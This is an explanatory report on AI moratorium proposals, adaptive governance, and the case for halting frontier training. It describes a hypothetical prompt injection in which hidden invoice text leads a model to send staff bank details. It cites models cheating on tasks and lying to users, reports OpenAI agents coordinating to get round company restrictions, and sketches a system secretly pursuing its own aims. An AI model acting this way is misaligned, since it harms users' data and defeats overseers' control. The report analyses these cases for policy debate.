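# Whether a moratorium on AI development is realistic, and the case for governing AI while it is in use

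## What a moratorium would stop, and how the question arose

A moratorium on AI development, often called a pause, usually means a halt to training AI models more capable than the best that already exist. The halt would last for a set time or until developers meet some condition. It would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The proposal reached the wider public in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Researchers, company heads and legislators have since proposed longer halts, outright bans, deliberate slowdowns, and rules that would not limit the pace of training.

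### How developers make and use a frontier model

A halt to training would affect only some stages of a model's life cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides that cycle into six stages. In the first, developers collect and clean data. In the second, pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio through a neural network, a program of many connected units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights"). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for data, specialised staff and "compute", which usually means both the amount of calculation and the chips that supply it.

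A pretrained model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use to a customer. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a program that runs. Much of alignment, the effort to make a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. Between rounds of post-training, developers test the model, including for dangers such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They then build the model into a product with filters and tools, put it to use, and keep updating it. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

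A company's staff often use a new AI system before its customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often give their staff versions that comply with any request, and may let an internal system change experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Regulators have no independent way to learn what these systems are or how staff use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, reports that internal use sometimes starts long before release. Much of the work that companies want from these systems is AI research. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

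### What each kind of restraint would change

Suppose a company sells a model called Model 5 and plans a more capable Model 6. Pretraining will run from January to March, followed by post-training and testing until May. Staff will get Model 6 in June and customers in August.

Under a moratorium, the January run does not begin, but customers keep Model 5 and the company keeps selling it. It is less clear what changes the company may make to Model 5 during the halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A halt that covered only large pretraining runs would still allow those methods, while a halt on capability itself would require someone to measure capability. Competitors could also catch up through distillation, which means training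 a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it would narrow the gap between companies without directly advancing the frontier. Chip factories would also keep running. If computing power built up during the halt, the first training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in capability, a problem known as compute overhang.

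A conditional pause does not change the January start. The company has promised to stop only if a model reaches a stated danger level before adequate safeguards exist. If the May tests show that Model 6 could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company cannot yet block such requests, work stops until it can. If the tests find no such ability, Model 6 goes on sale in August. Companies put these promises in frontier safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the core promise of these frameworks as withholding a risky model from release, which is much weaker than a promise to stop training it.

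Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. The company might start pretraining Model 6 in March, use less compute than it could afford, or keep the finished model away from its researchers for some weeks before they use it to build Model 7. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing in two essays in the autumn of 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the second, in which he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

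Delaying a model's release postpones only the date when customers get it. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to launch, might help people make biological weapons. The company spent almost a week on further tests, concluded that the model was less powerful than staff had feared, and released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Such a delay protects the public from what customers might do with a model, but does little about what might go wrong inside the company, where staff already have it. Suppose a company's staff have had Model 6 since June and the company postpones its August release. If staff use Model 6 for research in the meantime, Model 7 may arrive no later than it would have without the delay.

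People could keep using Model 5 in all four cases, because these restraints, as their proponents usually describe them, would not shut down chatbots already on the market.

### Two other policies with the same name

In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress proposed what newspapers also called an AI moratorium. It would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years and placed no limits on developers. Governors of both parties objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025) reports. The bill passed without the provision, and President Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

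The other measure called a moratorium is a halt to building data centres, the warehouses of chips on which companies train and run models. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 2026 most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York's legislature passed a one-year stop on permits for centres drawing more than 20 megawatts, but on 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order, the first statewide moratorium. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, a lawyers' briefing, describes many such measures as a way to gain time to develop permanent rules on energy, the environment and electricity bills. Developers have challenged them in court, and several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced theirs.

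Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national data centre moratorium in December 2025 and introduced a bill in March 2026. He wanted it to slow AI itself and "give democracy a chance to catch up", which links these halts to the argument about frontier training. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) collected the replies. Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thought companies would very probably build about the same capacity in other countries. Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI answered that anyone who fears for human survival should be glad of any proposal not to build immediately. A ban on new data centres would leave existing chips running, so it would affect training only slowly and indirectly.

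### The open letter of March 2023

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, drafted it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and others. The signatories wanted the pause to be immediate, public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, while policymakers created regulators, a system for tracking large pools of compute, and rules on liability for harm.

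Bengio and Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three research scientists at DeepMind, one of the laboratories the pause would have applied to, also signed. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023 and later passed 31,000. Somebody had shared it on social media before its embargo ended, and some of the early names were false.

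The organisers narrowed the request within days. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that they were not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on the use of systems already on the market. It suggests using the total computation in a training run to judge whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", a measure that fits less well now that so much improvement comes after pretraining. The organisers believed that the labs themselves would like a pause but felt unable to take one alone. They conceded that the governance measures they wanted would take longer than six months.

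Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on the day the news broke, Fortune (2023) reported. Yann LeCun of Meta, Bill Gates and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt also opposed it, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). Ng argued that the letter exaggerated the dangers, that a pause would delay useful products, and that six months would make little difference to work that would take decades. He added that a pause was unworkable unless governments imposed it, and that their intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. The organisers did not really dispute that governments would have to impose a pause, since they had asked them to step in. The two sides disagreed about whether a government halt would be worse than the risk.

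Other critics thought the signatories were themselves feeding hype about what language models could do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and that the letter left out safety problems with what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*).

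The companies kept developing AI. In May, Google (2023) announced more than 25 products and features running on a new model, PaLM 2, and described its successor, Gemini, as "still in training". Musk founded an AI company, xAI, four months after signing the letter. By the end of September, Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI had said its model would soon handle speech and images, according to Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI?* (2023).

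By Altman's account, OpenAI was already doing roughly what the letter asked. He said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5, told the Senate in May that it had no plans to do so within six months, and said in June that it was "nowhere close" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). His reasons were that the ideas for GPT-5 were not ready and that a lot of work had to come first, including safety audits. The months without a GPT-5 run are therefore poor evidence that the letter restrained anybody. OpenAI kept adding capabilities to GPT-4 throughout, which shows that a halt to the next big training run may interrupt little of a company's other work.

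The letter had more effect on politics than on training. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, while the White House was getting voluntary safety commitments from company heads and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. By then Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was talking about "slowing down" AI rather than a six-month pause. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought its authors had only lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

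### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

The dates of the EU, California and New York laws follow Kwon and Casper.

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute dates its open letter to this day, a week before the press reports it.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the six months named in the letter run out.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government hosts an international summit on the safety of frontier AI.
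- **February 2025:** Anthropic briefly delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet for safety tests.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, without the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level that it had promised in 2023, as Obsolete reports.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate strikes out the ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models take effect.
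- **22 September 2025:** The Future of Life Institute gives this date to its Statement on Superintelligence, a call to prohibit AI of that kind until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law.
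- **February to June 2026:** Anthropic holds back its model Mythos, by Amodei's account in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter.
- **25 March 2026:** Sanders introduces the data centre moratorium bill.
- **14 July 2026:** New York's governor orders the first statewide data centre moratorium.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes the first of the two essays on pacing.
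- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

### The four positions

There are four positions in this debate. Some people want to stop frontier training until somebody knows how to keep much more capable systems safe and under control, which they believe nobody yet does. Others want development to continue, but no faster than the work on safety and security can keep up. A third group opposes both a halt and a slowdown because they think the benefits are too large, the dangers too speculative or too manageable, and the rivals too close to justify holding back. A fourth group wants to govern AI in use. They believe developers will not stop regardless of what anyone wants, so governments and companies must make and revise the rules while the systems are already running. This last position is largely a prediction,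 while the other three concern what ought to happen, so a person may wish for a halt, expect none, and work on rules for systems in use.

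## The view that developers will not pause, so AI must be governed in use

The prediction that developers will not stop rests on an argument about competition and political power.

### The argument in five steps

1. Competition punishes whoever stops first. A company that stops training still has to pay its staff and chip suppliers, while its rivals go on improving and take its customers. The best support for this comes from company heads who want to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that development should slow. But the industry's proposals depend on rivals acting together and, to some extent, on regulation, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

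2. No authority will compel all of them to stop. An American order would not bind Chinese companies, and the Trump administration has favoured a light touch in the hope of staying ahead of China. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford whom The Times of Israel quotes, thinks a slowdown possible in theory but calls the cooperation it would need "highly unrealistic".

3. So development goes on, and it outruns legislation. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), points out. In only four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

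4. People already use the systems, and some faults appear only in use. Users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its public release, despite thorough testing beforehand, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*. Government safety institutes have mostly tested models such as GPT-4, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* explains, rather than the products that companies build from them.

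5. So governments and companies must write, test and revise the rules while the systems run. Waiting for a finished rulebook would leave present users unprotected, and the rulebook might well describe last year's models.

Users would need protection from faulty systems even during a moratorium, because they would keep the models they already have. The forecast about competition and governments is meant to support the larger claim that rules for systems in use are the most anyone can get.

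### Why not write the rules first

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Amodei says Anthropic asked only for transparency laws at first because it did not know enough about the risks to support more specific rules. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have produced paperwork and missed the worst risks. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own safety rules. A fixed list of requirements can direct most of the effort (he uses 95% as an illustration) to items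 that matter little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it would have had to obey an early law, but the organisers of the 2023 open letter faced the same problem when they proposed to measure capability by training compute.

Adaptive regulation is meant to spare regulators the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The regulator issues a provisional rule, watches what happens, and revises the rule on a set date or when a stated event occurs. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) contrast this with "one-and-done" requirements for disclosure and registration, and want AI and its governance to develop together. Without such revision, rule-writers face a dilemma that interface, a European think tank, describes in its account of the EU's code of practice for AI developers: very specific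 rules are obsolete before they take effect, and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

Much depends on what triggers a revision. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) sets out aviation's precise rules for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. A tool keeps its approval if neither it nor its surroundings have changed. If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and renew the parts of the approval that no longer hold. So after a change, the approval lapses unless the applicant can show that it still applies. American medical regulators take a similar approach to AI devices. The manufacturer lists in advance the changes its algorithm may undergo and the performance levels that would require a new submission. Under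 a rule of this kind, a chatbot's approval could lapse when the developer connects it to customers' bank accounts, even if the model's weights have not changed.

Reuel and Undheim concede that adaptive governance may provide too little oversight, leave companies uncertain, and invite capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control its regulator. Capture seems the hardest of these to avoid, because every revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules, and the companies know more about the technology than anyone else involved. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) raises the question of how regulators can deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful corporations, and recommends a public report on what did and did not work in the code's design.

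Planned revision also differs from improvisation. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American AI policy to hastily patched software. They argue that each time the government stretches a law written for some other purpose, the next problem becomes harder to fix. They want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data. Their criticism therefore applies to some governance of AI in use. A provisional rule with a review date and staff to review it would be planned revision, but it would need legislation that the view's more pessimistic supporters do not expect.

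### Resilience instead of restriction

The best-known theory behind this view comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general technologies such as electricity. If they are right, they say, drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would make matters much worse, so they do not see the lack of a pause as bad news. They present their account as the most likely course of events, not as a certainty.

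The argument begins with the pace of adoption. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will take decades. A high benchmark score shows that methods have improved, but it is a poor guide to how useful the model will be in a hospital or a law firm, where people have to change how they work. If effects arrive slowly, institutions have time to correct mistakes. Getting a model's aims right is also only one means of control. *AI as Normal Technology* lists others, such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-offs, and giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

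Proponents of this view conclude that policy should aim for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. For models that can find flaws in software, nonproliferation means trying to keep every such model away from criminals, while resilience means paying hospitals and water companies to repair their systems so that an attack does less damage. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the argument, lists four kinds of measure: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that help however AI turns out, and taking steps that assume people stay in control of it.

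*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. According to Stephen Downes's summary, Kapoor also objects that extraordinary intervention restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, limits the freedom of those not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

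According to Kapoor, the main objection to resilience is that it needs action and money from far more people than nonproliferation does. This is a problem for anyone who favors governing AI in use because they have given up on cooperation. If governments cannot get a handful of companies to stop, it is not obvious that they can get thousands of hospitals, utilities and laboratories to prepare. A decent reply is that partial success still helps, since a hospital that repairs its software is safer even if the next one does nothing, whereas a single defector could undo much of a worldwide halt. But the follow-up says that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify. It warns that if governments keep neglecting resilience, events will force them into harsher and less effective measures.

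The estimate of decades matters most here. Amodei thinks that if present trends continue for another year or two, AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A regulator that revises its rules every two years could keep up if change takes decades, but would be far too late if Amodei is right. The critic oliviahelens, writing in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

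### How the tools should work

The first measure is staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a small group, then to some businesses, then to everybody, and repairs the faults each group finds while they can harm only a few people. Developers can also use the order of access as a defence. An article in Lawfare suggests using systems that discover unknown software flaws to repair those flaws before hackers can get the same systems.

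After release, the developer has to notice when something goes wrong. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue in *Agile AI governance* (2026), a World Economic Forum article, that the most serious operational risks emerge after deployment, as systems adapt and interact with one another. They want continuous checks instead of periodic ones: automated attacks on the running system, alarms for unusual behaviour, and safeguards that tighten when a measurement crosses a threshold. They also say that organisations which monitor systematically have fewer delays, but they give no figures. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, and the article cites Cognizant's monitoring product as an example.

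Incident reporting lets companies learn from one another's accidents. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's code of practice gives developers two days from learning of an incident to report it if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a cybersecurity breach, and ten if a model is responsible for a death. Because companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga propose a safe harbour, a promise of lenient treatment for those who report early. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) presents aviation's culture of learning from failures as the example to follow.

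In an audit, outsiders check whether a company does what it says. In aviation, Zietsman explains, evidence must demonstrate the property in question and survive review by someone who did not produce it, so a large volume of test results is not enough by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access, which in Anthropic's plan includes desks, badges and laptops. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the terms.

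Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. No regulator has to foresee the harm, which suits people who are wary of new agencies. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing law to AI sector by sector, so that medical law would govern a diagnostic model and financial law a lending model. Lorica also thinks catastrophe is unlikely, which fits this preference, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent harms whose cause nobody can prove or whose cost exceeds everything the company owns.

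The last tool is the power to withdraw a model. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block or reverse a release if outside testing finds unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. The government has already done something similar without a law designed for it. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Such an order works on a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

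### One fault, from first report to changed rule

Suppose that in March the company behind Model 5 adds a feature that lets the model read a customer's email and send files. In April, a payroll clerk at a building firm notices that Model 5 has sent the staff's bank details to an unknown address. The model had followed instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice as white text on a white background.

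The developer hears about it on Tuesday. Its engineers search their logs for the same pattern, find nine other affected customers, and switch off file-sending that evening. If this counts as a cybersecurity breach under the EU code, the company has until Sunday to report it. The regulator already has two reports from other developers, each of which had looked like one customer's carelessness. With a third, its staff can see that any model that reads outsiders' documents and can send files is open to the same trick.

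An auditor then finds that the company tested Model 5 against hidden instructions in January, before the model could send anything, and that nobody repeated the test in March. The regulator issues a provisional rule that requires developers to repeat the test whenever they give a model a new way to act outside the customer's own systems, and requires a person to approve every file that leaves. When the rule comes up for review after a year, new reports show that clerks approve everything without reading it, so the regulator replaces the approval step with a list of permitted addresses. Meanwhile, the building firm sues for its losses.

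The process works here because a clerk noticed, the damage was limited, and the developer could turn the feature off. Even so, ten customers lost data before anybody changed anything. The process would have failed if the company had hidden the breach or the regulator had lacked staff to compare the reports. The failure would be worse with a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, because the first sign of harm might be an outbreak.

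### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if no company will stop by itself, a government might be able to stop them all. Laws are usually needed because of competitive pressure. A factory that pays to clean up its waste loses business to one that does not, until the law makes both pay. The signatories of the 2023 letter reasoned this way. The view that developers will not pause therefore depends on the claim that no authority will make them, which is supported largely by judgements about present politics, such as Wachter's. The June 2026 order shows that the US government can make a leading company withdraw a model at short notice. It is weak evidence about a worldwide halt to training, since it concerned access to one American company's finished models and lasted only weeks.

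Predicting that developers will not pause can also make a pause less likely. If everyone who wants a pause expects none and works on product rules instead, politicians will hear little demand for one.

Rules that begin at release have a second gap, which would remain even if the forecast were certain. They would miss Model 6 during its two months of internal use, and the company might decide not to sell it at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* explains why competition may lead developers to release less to outsiders and keep the advantage for themselves. In the primer's gravest scenario, a system secretly pursues its own aims while gaining access to resources through its role in AI research, and no outside user, such as a payroll clerk, would be there to notice.

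Supporters of governing AI in use can answer that employees are users too, and extend the rules to them. Lorica considers one such rule, which would require a laboratory to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next. Lorica finds this more practical, in principle, than a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nobody has said clearly what that ban would cover, including whether it would apply to a coding agent that improves a training program. But Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had passed. If an outside body did so and its refusal were binding, work on the next model would stop until somebody fixed the fault, and governing in use would closely resemble a conditional pause.

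*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of responsible-AI work under competitive pressure, concludes that consultation may not be enough under such pressure and that oversight needs the ability to delay a deployment.

### The plane, and what aviation does

People often describe this approach as building the plane while flying it. The phrase is older than the AI debate. In 2000, a television advertisement for Electronic Data Systems showed a crew riveting the skin onto an airliner in flight while the passengers sat in the wind. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Build the plane while you’re flying it’* (2016) calls the phrase a Silicon Valley cliché and links it to the habit of repeatedly releasing and fixing software. Max Ventilla, who ran a chain of small experimental schools, described his business in much the same way. His schools already had pupils, so the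 phrase can serve as an excuse by making unfinished work sound like a method.

Red Clover Advisors, a consultancy, uses the aircraft metaphor as an uncomfortable description of AI regulation so far. The newsletter writer oshackleton, in *Responsible AI on a Moving Faultline* (2026), uses it to argue for a governance programme. In that version, the manufacturer can also alter the aircraft remotely, and officials are rewriting the tests that certified it, so a single approval at the start cannot be enough.

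Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, has made the most confident argument by comparison with aircraft. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that safety would come by "iterative refinement", as it did with cars and aeroplanes. He accepted that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people.

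The metaphor fails because nobody builds airliners this way. Stuart Russell told a United Nations meeting, the ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024), that an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before anyone can sell it. In his June essay, Amodei likewise uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for testing AI before release. Even Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants development to go "as fast as we can", says companies should never ship products before they are ready, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* (2026).

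Supporters of governing AI in use have a good technical reply, which is that neural networks can't be certified the way critical aircraft software is. For software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, aviation's rules require engineers to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that matches no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a specification, and it may give different answers to the same question. Zietsman reports that Europe's aviation regulators have recognised the problem. A person who wants a moratorium may respond that a system nobody can certify should not be used.

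A second reply, that the passengers are already aboard, applies to Model 5, whose users cannot wait for a perfect rulebook, but not to Model 6 before the company has trained it. The metaphor hides this difference by treating every model as part of one long flight. Lawfare, which argues for rules on the development, deployment and use of AI together, points out that aviation combines approval before the first flight with rules on maintenance and on who may fly. A certificate does not remove commercial pressure, however. *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warns that a looming launch date tempts companies into shortcuts that then become habits.

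Most supporters of governing in use could accept tests before release without changing their position much, since monitoring and revision would still be necessary afterwards. Amodei, however, thinks the comparison with aircraft may not hold for long. He writes that the most powerful systems may become less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon, and that the measures he now proposes might then be too weak.

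## The case for stopping frontier training

Governing AI in use depends on somebody noticing a fault, turning the system off and repairing it. People who want to stop frontier training think this will fail for a system capable enough to prevent anyone from turning it off. They usually call such a system superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and gives the fullest version of the case. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of such systems.

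### Why the stop would have to come before the danger

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most AI disasters, including wars, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They treat loss of control differently because it would be permanent, with no chance to recall the AI or try again with a better design. An AI with aims of its own might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

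They expect this because an automatic process sets the models' hundreds of billions of weights, and no engineer can write a goal into them or reliably read one out. Companies have yet to solve problems that are much easier. Users still talk models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. According to the paper, harder problems will probably appear "only at advanced capability levels where humanity would be unable to recover from failures".

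Cheating and lying by AI models show that developers can't reliably control what training produces, but not that a more capable model would try to overpower anyone. Scher and colleagues say they are offering intuitions on this second point, not a full defence. They base their policy on a probability instead, reporting that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened. But the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, so the argument requires only that the probability not be negligible, and somebody who puts it at one in a million can consistently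 reject the argument.

The other half of the case is that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous capability. A developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, and by then the weights exist, staff may already be using them, and thieves could copy them. If the model can deceive testers, the tests may find nothing. Scher and colleagues conclude that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". A conditional pause starts only after a test has found the danger, which on this view is too late.

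An obvious objection is that if nobody knows where the danger begins, nobody knows whether Model 6 is near it, and a halt might come several models too early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, proved less powerful than Anthropic's safety staff had feared. Supporters of a halt accept this risk because they think losing some benefits for a while is better than stopping too late, which cannot be corrected. But the loss is temporary only if the halt can be lifted.

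### Why not wait, and pause later

Scher and colleagues argue that waiting also makes a halt harder to carry out. Every year there are more chips in more places, and governments that come to see AI as a strategic weapon may build secret facilities. Training methods also improve, so the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need less than half of one per cent of the original amount. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as large training runs, though they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

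Once someone has trained a dangerous model, stopping further training is no longer enough. Authorities would also have to control how people run the model, which requires more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore wanted a halt before any AI could automate AI research, but that moment may have arrived. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If METR is right, MIRI's reasoning implies that a halt to training would now also need rules on the use of existing models.

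Supporters of a halt also point to an accident that came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The incident is good evidence that developers don't know in advance what their systems will do, but weaker evidence for irreversibility, since OpenAI did find out.

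Scher and colleagues also respond to advocates of resilience, who would rather prepare society to withstand attacks. They think AI will make some weapons, possibly including biological ones, cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get capable models before everyone has patched their software. Giving defenders early access to the models might solve this problem for software, but it would help less against a pathogen, because vaccines take longer to distribute than software updates.

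### What the proposals would halt

Four recent proposals share much of this reasoning but would stop different things.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is the broadest and least specific of the proposals for a halt. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. It also does not clearly rule out the next frontier model, because a company could train that model and maintain that it is not superintelligence.

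MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would ban frontier training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and inspectors would check how owners use their chips. The proposed limit is below the amount used to train some models already on the market, such as DeepSeek-R1, so new training runs would have to be smaller than some past ones. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt because they estimate that an American halt alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

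Plan A is a detailed scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the central measure as a pause of a couple of years in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards. Development then continues under negotiated limits. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in the group's economic model, the average person still becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s.

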